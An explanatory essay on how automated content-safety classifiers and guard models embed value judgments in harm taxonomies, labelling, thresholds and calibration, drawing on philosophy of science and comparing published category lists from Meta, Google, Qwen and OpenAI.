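# How Automated Safety Classifiers Hide the Value Judgments Built into Them

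## What is a safety classifier, and who decides what when it is built?

A safety classifier is an automated system that sorts text or images by whether they are harmful or break a policy. Social networks use classifiers to find posts to take down, and companies that run chatbots use them to check what people type and what the chatbot answers. The output is usually a label such as "unsafe" or a number between 0 and 1. Building a classifier involves many decisions about what counts as harm, whose opinion settles a doubtful case and which mistakes are worse. Many of these decisions are value judgments, which facts alone cannot settle.

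Online platforms automate moderation on a very large scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months of 2026. Platforms reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total includes decisions about product listings as well as speech, so it is only a rough guide to how often platforms automatically moderate what people write.

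### The kinds of classifier in use

Some classifiers return a score. Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, rates how toxic a comment is, and publishers and platforms have used it for years to manage online conversations. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. The developer guide *Moderation* describes OpenAI's similar free service, which takes text or an image and returns scores for 13 categories, such as hate and self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag.

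A guard model checks the messages users send to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Most guard models are language models trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. Well-known ones include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on a newer one, calls guard models "a common safety layer" for chatbots and similar products.

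An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model asked to rate or label content under a policy written into its prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the practice as spreading among platforms, usually with human moderators overseeing the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to language models as Perspective closes.

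The categories overlap. ShieldGemma is a guard model that returns a probability, and OpenAI's scoring service now runs on a model derived from the general-purpose GPT-4o.

### A slur repeated in order to condemn it

Someone might post the following, with the slur spelled out: "My shift manager called me a [slur] in front of everyone today. Nobody should have to hear that at work."

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The manager used the slur, while the writer mentions it to condemn it. Human readers usually notice the difference, but classifiers often haven't. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems on replies that quote or echo hateful statements in order to rebut them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20% of these replies as hateful, and GPT-4 wrongly marked about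 9%. Both systems are now old, and rebutting a stranger differs somewhat from reporting what happened to you. But the study linked GPT-4's errors to confusing mention with use. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, and under 5% of those it had read correctly.

A moderator might reasonably think the post should come down because a slur written out in full hurts the people who scroll past it, whatever the writer meant.

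### From a list of harms to a deleted post

Policy staff usually start by choosing the categories of harm. The list of categories and their definitions is called the harm taxonomy. Sometimes an outside body supplies it. Llama Guard 3, for example, uses 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose working group also included academics and civil society. Taxonomies group harms differently. OpenAI separates hate from harassment, while the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts hate speech, insults and "offensive language" under "Unethical Acts". People who work on later stages receive the names and definitions, but not the arguments about what to leave out.

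The next step is to write the labelling guidelines, the instructions for whoever will label the examples. Policy experts tend to write these too, often with researchers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI refined the guidelines for an early version of its moderation model. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and on texts where outside annotators and internal auditors had disagreed, then made the guidelines more precise. OpenAI's taxonomy treats hateful language as acceptable when someone quotes it to comment on it, so the workplace post is acceptable under that rule.

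Engineers then collect examples, and seemingly technical choices about which ones to include can matter a good deal. Because harmful text is rare, only 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was hateful. The team therefore also picked out texts that an earlier version of the model had scored high or was unsure about, which raised the share to about 3%. This is a sensible way to save labelling effort, but it lets the old model influence what the new one learns from. The mix of examples can also cause errors. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and Markov and colleagues suspect that this is why their model marked the phrase on its own as hate. A slur that appears mostly in attacks can lead to the same mistake. An annotator who reads texts one at a time can't notice these patterns across the dataset.

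Contract workers, volunteers and, increasingly, other models do the labelling. OpenAI hired annotators through outside vendors. The Qwen Team had several of its own language models label the data and checked the results against a small human-labelled set. Human annotators disagree even when they belong to the group that a slur targets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked members of three such communities about posts containing slurs. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research networks and given no training, so the exact figures won't generalise, but agreement that low is hard to attribute to a few careless people.

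The team that runs the dataset chooses how to combine these opinions into one label per item. The rule may be a majority vote, a discussion or the verdict of one more person. For a set of posts from the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two annotators disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other 10. In two harder batches, the third annotator alone settled all 283 disagreements. The combined labels become the reference labels, which are treated as correct in training and testing and which many people call "ground truth". If the team passes on only these labels, people who use the dataset can't tell which posts the annotators disagreed on.

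Machine-learning engineers train the model on those labels and choose the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples, compared with an even split, made its model more permissive, moving some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe" even though the policy had not changed. People who download a finished model can't see these choices unless its makers documented them.

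For a system that returns scores, someone must also set the threshold above which content gets flagged. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) calls this "a value choice". It can be hard to tell who made that choice. OpenAI's flag depends on a threshold that the company does not publish in its guide. Developers can ignore the flag and apply their own threshold to the scores. A software library may also set one. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation guardrail* gives a default of 0.5, so an application using the library can reject a text that OpenAI did not flag. The person who wrote the text is unlikely to know that these thresholds exist.

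Finally, the platform or the application's developer decides whether a flag means blocking the text, warning its author, logging it or sending it to a person. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions. Human review can only correct mistakes in the posts that reach a reviewer, and many systems forward only those the model is unsure about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* warns that a model can be most confident where people disagree most. As a result, satire, coded language and slurs that a community has reclaimed may never reach a reviewer.

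Palla and colleagues describe how policy experts traditionally wrote the rules and machine-learning teams turned them into datasets and models, often with little collaboration between the two. With an LLM judge, whoever writes the prompt can skip the labelled training set. But when a verdict is wrong, it is harder to tell whether the policy was badly worded or the model misapplied it.

For the workplace post, a reasonable choice at any single step can be enough to flip the outcome:

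| Step | The post stays up | The post comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | "Hate" covers attacks on people for who they are | The list also has "offensive language", whoever is speaking |
| Guidelines | Quoting a slur to criticise it is acceptable | Any slur counts, since annotators can't verify motives |
| Examples | Many come from people recounting abuse | Nearly all are attacks |
| Labelling | The annotator reads the post as testimony | The annotator thinks the word hurts readers regardless |
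| Merging | Three of five annotators accept it, and the majority rules | Two votes for "harmful" are enough |
| Training | Two safe examples for every unsafe one | Equal numbers of each |
| Threshold | The post scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7 | The post scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5 |
| Action | A moderator reads the flagged post and keeps it | Software deletes the flagged post at once |

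### Counting the mistakes

A score is the number, usually from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives to a piece of content. A score of 0.7 can be read as "70% likely to be harmful" only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 carry the harmful label.

Once a threshold has turned scores into verdicts, there are two ways to be wrong. A wrong block, or false positive, is acceptable content that the classifier flags. A missed harm, or false negative, is harmful content that it lets through. Which of them costs more is a question about values. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 carry the reference label "harmful":

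| | Labelled harmful | Labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 (wrong blocks) |
| Let through | 20 (missed harms) | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73. Accuracy is 94%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%. This is why people who work with rare harms prefer F1.

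All of these figures are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If the label on the workplace post were changed from "harmful" to "acceptable", the same flag would count as a wrong block instead of a success. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this effect clearly. Its model has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On the ToxicChat test set, the largest version gets an F1 of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, it does better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. Presumably the people who built the two tests drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test. A real deployment could not do this, because its operators have to pick a mode before they know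 the right answers.

Llama Guard 3's scores vary similarly. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a report on Polish-language classifiers, cites an F1 of 0.939 for it on English chatbot responses. In the Qwen Team's tests, also on English responses, its F1 ranges from 0.45 to 0.90. The tests use different texts as well as different labels, so labelling cannot explain the whole gap, but an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

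### Containing, hiding and being wrong

Critics of safety classifiers tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a classifier contains value judgments, that it hides them, and that those judgments are bad.

The claim that classifiers contain value judgments is the easiest to show, and some builders make it themselves. Markov and colleagues acknowledge "a range of normative and subjective decisions" throughout the process, from taxonomy to labels. There is also a strong argument that nobody could build a classifier without such judgments.

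Value judgments are hidden to different degrees, depending partly on who is looking. OpenAI's 2022 paper states the exemption for quoted hate speech, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate in two sentences that do not mention it. The sheet gives an accuracy figure for each category, but no labelling instructions, description of the annotators or thresholds. It does link to the 2022 paper, so a determined developer could find the exemption, though not learn whether it still applies. Guard models often disclose less. Of the 18 that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated, three explain their verdicts. Other makers are more open about one of the value judgments in their systems. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that one guard model, Aegis-Guard, comes in a "Defensive" and a "Permissive" version, and Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which shows developers that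 they still have a decision to make.

Showing that a value judgment is bad takes a moral argument, whether the judgment is hidden or visible. The exemption for quoted slurs may be a good rule even if few people know about it. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy, by contrast, is public, and it lists racial slurs as violations. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, do not violate the policy. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for detecting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, while the risk of missing real abuse increased. People who worry mainly about silencing the groups that slurs target will call this an improvement, but those who worry mainly about missed abuse may not, even though both can read the full policy.

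## Could a classifier be free of value judgments?

Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether a scientist could, in principle, reach conclusions without making moral judgments. Their arguments also apply to classifiers, because both scientists and classifiers draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. Training data obviously contain social prejudice and engineers work under commercial pressure, but in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson asks the harder question of whether even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to money and status, could build a value-free algorithm.

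### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument for answering no comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought the usual arguments were weak. People do choose research problems for moral reasons, but they choose them before the research starts. Rudner wanted to find value judgments inside the research itself, and argued as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
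2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

We want to be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

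Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. "Inductive risk", a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so a scientist's mistake can do damage far outside the laboratory. Scientists, like anyone else, should consider the harm their errors could foreseeably cause.

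Flagging the post about the shift manager's slur means accepting the hypothesis that it breaks the rule against hate. The evidence is only two sentences, with no tone of voice or knowledge of the writer. A mistaken flag wastes a minute if it only puts the post in a moderator's queue, but it silences someone who was reporting racist abuse if it deletes the post and suspends the account. Leaving up a real attack also harms the people it targets. Nobody can say how much evidence is enough without comparing these harms. Johnson makes the same point about software that detects human shapes, where 70% accuracy is tolerable for switching on office lights but not for steering a car.

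### Report a number and let others decide

Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) rejected the first step. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on who will receive the vaccine, which the hypothesis doesn't mention. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. The strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The scientist should therefore give both the probability and let each decide.

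This suits classifiers well, since the same score may be used in a homework helper for ten-year-olds and a forum where adults talk about abuse they have suffered. There is also a political case for it. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions rather than a handful of experts should set collective goals. One might also say that a few engineers at a classifier company should not decide how rude people may be on thousands of websites.

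Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only report probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which may also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that his view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. The dispute continues. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgments, while Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

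In the strongest case for a value-free classifier, the provider would publish a policy that defines each category, train a model to follow it, and check that the scores are calibrated. It would release the scores without a flag or a recommended threshold, and customers would choose their own thresholds and take responsibility for the results. OpenAI's moderation service partly fits this description, since developers can ignore its flag and use the scores.

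Betz would let the provider hedge in other ways too. Scientists can report a range instead of a single number, show what several models predict, or say what follows from a given assumption. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its authors guidance on expressing uncertainty. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, objects that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

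Rudner's answer has some force against such a provider, which still has to decide whether its tests support the factual claim that its scores are calibrated. That can be hard to decide when the content is rare. At the rate OpenAI found in its own traffic, 10,000 randomly chosen texts would include only about 17 hateful ones. The provider can publish the sample size and a margin of error, as Betz would advise. Douglas replies, in a later book that Betz quotes, that dismissing the remaining uncertainty as unimportant is a moral judgment. Betz thinks such doubts eventually become as unreasonable as doubting that the external world exists. He seems right when the content is common and the test set is large, but Douglas has a point when there are only 17 examples.

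### What a threshold cannot change

The meaning of a calibrated score depends on how people assigned the labels. Suppose two providers each label the same 100 posts, all quoting a slur to condemn it. The first provider's guidelines allow such posts, and its annotators mark 10 of them as hateful. The second provider's guidelines count any slur as hate, and its annotators mark 95. If both then train well-calibrated models, similar posts will score about 0.10 on one and 0.95 on the other, though neither provider has made a statistical error.

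A customer of the second provider who wants to keep such posts up could raise the threshold to 0.97. But if slurs aimed at strangers also score 0.95, those will stay up too, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks posts.

Annotators also face Rudner's problem each time they label a doubtful case. Douglas describes a dioxin study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different results. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system meant to make things clearer, but they still disagreed and had to vote, calling it a consensus when four of them agreed.

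A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. One who classes them all as cancer may cause needless costs for industry. Regulators who receive only the tumour counts can't undo either choice, and neither can a statistician who turns the counts into a careful probability. Similarly, an annotator who follows the rule "if in doubt, mark it as harmful" accepts that more harmless content will be blocked so that less harmful content is missed. The scores already reflect that choice when the customer adjusts the threshold.

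Even promising calibrated scores means favouring one idea of fairness over others. Judges across the United States use a program called COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Johnson recounts that the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of these scores in 2016 and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning* that later work showed the scores were fair by a common measure, calibration, because people with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate in each group. Researchers then proved that, outside trivial cases, calibrated scores can't also give both groups the same rates of false positives and false negatives.

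A small invented example shows why. A model gives every post a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, the scores are calibrated in two communities, and the customer blocks everything above 0.5:

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scored 0.8 | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Posts labelled harmful | 50 | 26 |
| Wrong blocks | 10 of 50 acceptable posts (20%) | 2 of 74 acceptable posts (3%) |
| Missed harms | 10 of 50 harmful posts (20%) | 18 of 26 harmful posts (69%) |

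People in community A lose far more of their acceptable posts, while people in community B see far more of the harmful posts aimed at them. A provider that guarantees only calibration has decided, perhaps without noticing, that calibration matters more than these differences.

Johnson doubts that reporting and deciding stay separate in practice. The company behind COMPAS describes assessment as the first of five steps and leaves the rest to practitioners, but research shows that risk scores influence judges. Most machine-learning programs do more than estimate a probability, because people use them to automate decisions, as in much content moderation.

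Jeffrey's reply therefore moves one value judgment, the choice of threshold, from the provider to the customer. This may well be an improvement, since the customer knows more about the people who use its site. But the provider still makes the judgments that go into the labels.

### Words that describe and judge

A classifier that never made a mistake would carry no inductive risk, but it would still depend on value judgments. Philosophers call words such as "courage" and "cruelty" thick concepts, because they describe something and evaluate it at the same time. "Toxic", "harmful" and "hateful" work the same way. Someone who calls a post hateful is both describing it and condemning it.

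In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because data can confirm or refute it only after researchers have decided what well-being is. Some psychologists define it as a favourable balance of good feelings over bad ones, and sample people's experiences. Others define it as life satisfaction, and ask people to judge their lives overall. Still others define it as flourishing, and ask about competence, achievement and meaning, among other things. A tired parent might score low on the first measure and high on the third.

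The researchers start with a concept that people dispute, settle on a definition precise enough to study (the construct), and then find a way to measure it. Builders of classifiers do the same with "hateful", and each reasonable construct leads to a different measurement and potentially a different verdict on the workplace post:

| What "hateful" means | How to measure it | The workplace post |
|---|---|---|
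| The writer wants to demean a group | Annotators judge the writer's motive | Not hateful |
| The words hurt members of the group | Members of the group say how the post affects them | Opinions may differ |
| The text contains a slur | Software searches for listed words | Hateful |

A perfect measure of one construct can be a poor measure of another. Sometimes a measure is also inaccurate for the construct it is meant to capture. Nobody can observe every crime, so people who study reoffending often count new arrests instead, and Johnson notes that arrests reflect systemic bias against Black people. A platform that measured harm by counting user complaints would have a similar problem, because people also complain about opinions they dislike.

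Alexandrova stresses that mixed claims are separate from inductive risk, because they would contain value judgments even if nobody used moral considerations to decide how much evidence was enough. Jeffrey's reply therefore doesn't remove these judgments. "There is a 70% probability that this post is hateful" depends on a definition of "hateful" just as much as "this post is hateful" does.

### "It only applies the policy"

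An engineer might object that a classifier only predicts whether a post breaks the policy, and doesn't judge anyone. Alexandrova discusses and rejects a general form of this defence, which Ernest Nagel gave in 1961. Nagel distinguished appraising from estimating. We appraise when we endorse an ideal and judge whether something lives up to it. We estimate when we judge how far something has the features the ideal calls for, whatever we think of the ideal, as an atheist does when judging whether a meal is kosher.

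There is a lot of truth in this objection. Whether most of a group of trained annotators would mark a post as hateful under a given set of guidelines is a factual question. People who reject the guidelines can still answer it, and can agree that the model got it wrong. Betz makes the related point that someone who says "if we accept these values, this follows" has not asserted the values. "This post breaks rule 4 of this site's policy" is therefore a more modest claim than "this post is toxic", and easier to defend. The objection is also fair to annotators, who may apply a rule without believing in it.

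A company can't defend a policy it wrote by saying that its software follows that policy. A company that adopts a policy from elsewhere has still chosen which one to adopt.

Written rules also don't settle every case. A rule that permits quoting a slur "to criticise it" doesn't settle whether a comedian may repeat one when he clearly disapproves of it but also clearly enjoys saying it. The pathologists had written standards and still ended up voting. Anyone who decides such a case adds to the policy, and so does a language model that applies the written policy directly.

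Readers also tend to miss the "if". A number labelled "hate" looks like a fact about the post, but it is a prediction of what certain annotators would say under certain guidelines. Alexandrova has met scientists who say their job is only to study how people's experiences relate to other factors, not to work out what true well-being is. In the blog post *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls this attitude "a big mistake". A provider that names its score "hate" or "toxicity" is in much the same position. The provider could say if the score only means "matches our guidelines", but customers are probably buying it because they want less hate on their sites.

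### Which choices are unavoidable

Johnson believes that value judgments also affect the technical design. Data alone never determine a single conclusion, so engineers have to add assumptions, such as a preference for simpler models. Johnson argues that social values shape which assumptions seem sensible. One of Johnson's examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. A single dose was simpler, but twenty years later it turned out that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should.

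Sterkenburg objects to part of this argument because the extra assumption may be an ordinary factual belief. For example, chemists who believe that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can generalise from a sample of a salt without making a moral judgment. People who can't ultimately justify such a belief don't have to rely on moral values instead. But Sterkenburg agrees that value judgments inevitably enter when people build real systems, and treats the choice of outputs, and of the loss function that measures errors during training, as part of stating the problem rather than solving it.

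An engineer can often choose between two training algorithms by seeing which one makes fewer errors, but can't decide what should count as an error that way. Somebody has to define the category, settle the doubtful cases, weigh wrong blocks against missed harms and judge when the tests are good enough for a release. A company can pass some of these decisions to its customers, an outside body or the people whose posts it checks. Leaving a threshold at 0.5 because that was the default is also a choice, even if nobody thought about it.

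This doesn't mean the verdicts are arbitrary. Douglas says that values have no direct place in deciding what is true. They affect how much evidence we should demand, but a moderator's dislike of a writer is not evidence that the writer's post is hateful. Some verdicts also don't depend on the disputed choices. Under every definition in the table above, a model is wrong if it flags "Thanks for the lentil recipe" as hateful or fails to flag a threat to burn down a neighbour's house that includes a slur.

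Alexandrova proposes that scientists who make mixed claims should make their value assumptions explicit, check whether their results survive disagreement about those assumptions, and consult the people concerned. A provider could run this check by labelling a sample of posts under several reasonable definitions and counting how many verdicts change. The verdicts on the recipe and the threat would be the same under every definition, but the verdict on the workplace post would change under some of them, and a provider that wanted to defend it would have to give reasons for its definition.

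## What does a list of harm categories decide?

Whoever writes a list of harm categories has to decide which harms to include, where each category ends, and whether some categories matter more than others. Providers have made these decisions differently, so a text that breaks one provider's rules may not be covered by another's.

### Four lists side by side

Meta took most of its list for Llama Guard 3 and 4 from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the older model, lists MLCommons' 13 hazards and one more, for attempts to abuse tools that run code. Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma lists only four kinds of harm. In the table below, a dash means no category names the subject, although a broader one may cover some of it.

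| Subject | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 14 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Violence and weapons | "Violent Crimes", "Indiscriminate Weapons" | "Dangerous content" | "Violent" | "violence", "violence/graphic", "illicit/violent" |
| Other crime | "Non-Violent Crimes" | – | "Non-violent Illegal Acts" | "illicit" |
| Suicide and self-harm | "Suicide & Self-Harm" | – | "Suicide & Self-Harm" | "self-harm" and two subtypes |
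| Sex | "Sex-Related Crimes", "Child Sexual Exploitation", "Sexual Content" | "Sexually explicit" | "Sexual Content or Sexual Acts" | "sexual", "sexual/minors" |
| Hate | "Hate" | "Hate" | Part of "Unethical Acts" | "hate", "hate/threatening" |
| Harassment and insults | – | "Harassment" | Part of "Unethical Acts" | "harassment", "harassment/threatening" |
| Defamation | "Defamation" | – | Part of "Unethical Acts" | – |
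| Medical, legal or financial advice | "Specialized Advice" | – | – | – |
| Privacy | "Privacy" | – | "Personally Identifiable Information" | – |
| Copyright | "Intellectual Property" | – | "Copyright Violation" | – |
| Politics | "Elections" | – | "Politically Sensitive Topics" | – |
| Attacks on the software | "Code Interpreter Abuse" | – | "Jailbreak" | – |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write that a named dentist, who has never been in court, went to prison for fraud. Llama Guard has a category for this, and Qwen3Guard has a broader one that includes it. OpenAI's and Google's classifiers have no such category, so they aren't designed to flag the text unless it also counts as harassment. Low scores in all 13 of OpenAI's categories show only that the text doesn't resemble those kinds of harm, but a developer might conclude that it is harmless.

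A longer list isn't necessarily stricter. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23 categories, but one very broad category can cover more than many narrow ones. The definition of "Unethical Acts" in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* begins with "any immoral or unethical content or acts" and gives examples including injustice, stereotypes, threats and extremism. A catch-all like this can cover harms that nobody foresaw. But a user whose message is labeled "Unethical Acts" can't tell whether the problem was an insult, a stereotype or a libel, and would struggle to argue that the message falls outside the category. The Qwen Team says it wanted to cover "widely recognized societal and ethical safety concerns", but in describing the policy it doesn't say who wrote the list or how they chose what to put on it.

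### What gets left off

MLCommons has documented its process much better. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) describes how a few of its authors wrote most of the original 13-hazard list over 10 weeks, with comments from a working group whose weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 people. They interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society and read more than 25 existing taxonomies. Each hazard on the list had to be widely recognized internationally as illegal or pose a particularly high risk to society or to individuals.

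To apply the last two criteria, someone has to judge which risks are high enough. The team also compared its list with 17 others and found similar categories. This is weaker support than it seems, because the team had studied many taxonomies before writing its own.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of a test of how well chatbots resist harmful requests. It covers 12 hazards, and elections now fall under "specialized advice". The paper lists what is missing, including bias and environmental impact. Peter Mattson, one of the working group's chairs, told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) that the test is about "AI product safety", meaning hazards to users or from them. This is a sensible limit for a product test, but a buyer who sees a good safety grade may not realise that the test did not check whether the chatbot stereotypes women.

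Categories can also disappear when a provider moves from text to images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's image classifier, covers sexually explicit material, violence and gore, and dangerous content. It drops hate and harassment, so a racist caricature with no nudity, blood or danger fits none of the three categories. OpenAI likewise applies its harassment category only to text. Hateful pictures may be harder to judge than hateful sentences, but someone who uses these classifiers on images still gets no warning about the caricature.

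### Where a category ends

Two lists can name the same harm but differ in what counts as an example of it. Under MLCommons' version 1.0, it is unacceptable for a chatbot to correctly say that the polls close at 8 p.m. and add nothing else, because voting advice needs a disclaimer or a link to an official source. If the chatbot wrongly says 10 p.m. but advises the user to check with the election office, the response is acceptable, because Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to look for a disclaimer and not to judge accuracy.

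Llama Guard 4 has the opposite rule. Its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, defines the elections category as factually incorrect information about how elections work, so only the wrong answer is a violation, with or without a disclaimer.

Both rules are defensible. Wrong polling times cause the harm, so Meta's definition is closer to what people care about. But an annotator can spot a disclaimer in seconds, while checking polling hours across a whole country takes research. Meta acknowledges in its card that judging content about elections and defamation properly may take current factual knowledge, which the classifier may lack.

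The same difference affects people who ask for medical or legal advice. MLCommons accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but the Llama Guard 4 card counts any response that contains "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" as a violation. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might reasonably prefer imperfect advice with a warning to no advice.

MLCommons allows a chatbot to describe a violent crime but not to encourage or enable it. Qwen3Guard's "Violent" category includes "depictions of violence", which, read literally, covers the battle scenes in a war novel.

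Definitions of hate also differ. Vidgen and colleagues based the protected groups in the MLCommons list on anti-discrimination law in the United States and Britain. Their category includes attacks on people for their age, but not for their profession, political affiliation or criminal record. "Police officers are parasites" is therefore not hate on the MLCommons list. It could still be harassment under OpenAI's definition, which covers harassing language towards "any target", and it is presumably an insult under Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts". "Old people are parasites" is hate in the original MLCommons version. Meta adopted that taxonomy for Llama Guard 4, but the model card gives its own list of protected characteristics, which doesn't include age.

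A single classifier can have more than one published definition of the same harm category. The Llama Guard 4 card that NVIDIA reproduces defines sexual content as responses that "contain erotica". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a guide for developers who use the model, adds depictions of nude adults to that category and content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" to hate. Developers can paste either version into the model's instructions or write their own, so users can't tell from the name "Llama Guard 4" which definition applied.

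### Whether some harms are worse

Most people would say that helping someone abuse a child is worse than reproducing song lyrics without permission. The overall MLCommons grade doesn't reflect this. It depends on the percentage of a chatbot's answers that break the rules, and the official test has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards. Imagine one chatbot that gives 120 bad answers, all about copyright, and another that gives 120, all about child sexual exploitation:

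120 ÷ 12,000 = 1% for both.

They would get the same overall grade. Separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, but the overall grade is meant for people without technical training who are deciding whether to buy or release a system. Meta also gives the 13 MLCommons categories equal weight when it reports Llama Guard 4's average performance. Equal weights are simple, and any other set would need defending, but choosing them is still a judgment that all the harms are equally bad.

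OpenAI leaves more of the judgment about severity to its customers. It scores threatening harassment separately from other harassment, and sexual content involving minors separately from other sexual content, so a customer can respond more severely to the worse kind. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label rates the severity of individual texts rather than categories.

MLCommons does rank its hazards in one respect, by deciding which of them a customer may switch off. Sexual content and specialised advice are "contextual" hazards, which an application can exclude if they aren't relevant to it. The other 10 form "a baseline for all models in all regions". An erotic-fiction app can therefore drop the sexual content category, but a satirical magazine can't drop defamation.

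### Political questions in Taiwan

A published definition may also not match what the classifier blocks. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a version of Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese text and compared it with other guard models. Their material came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from a popular Taiwanese discussion board, along with some unsafe prompts written by a language model. Of the 665 test prompts, 532 (80%) were labeled "safe".

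In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 21 of the safe prompts, a false positive rate of 0.039. TWGuard's rate was 0.002, which works out to one prompt. Eighteen of the prompts Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked involved politics. One of these asked the chatbot to speak as Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, and give a neutral statement on the Russia-Ukraine war and what it might mean for Taiwan.

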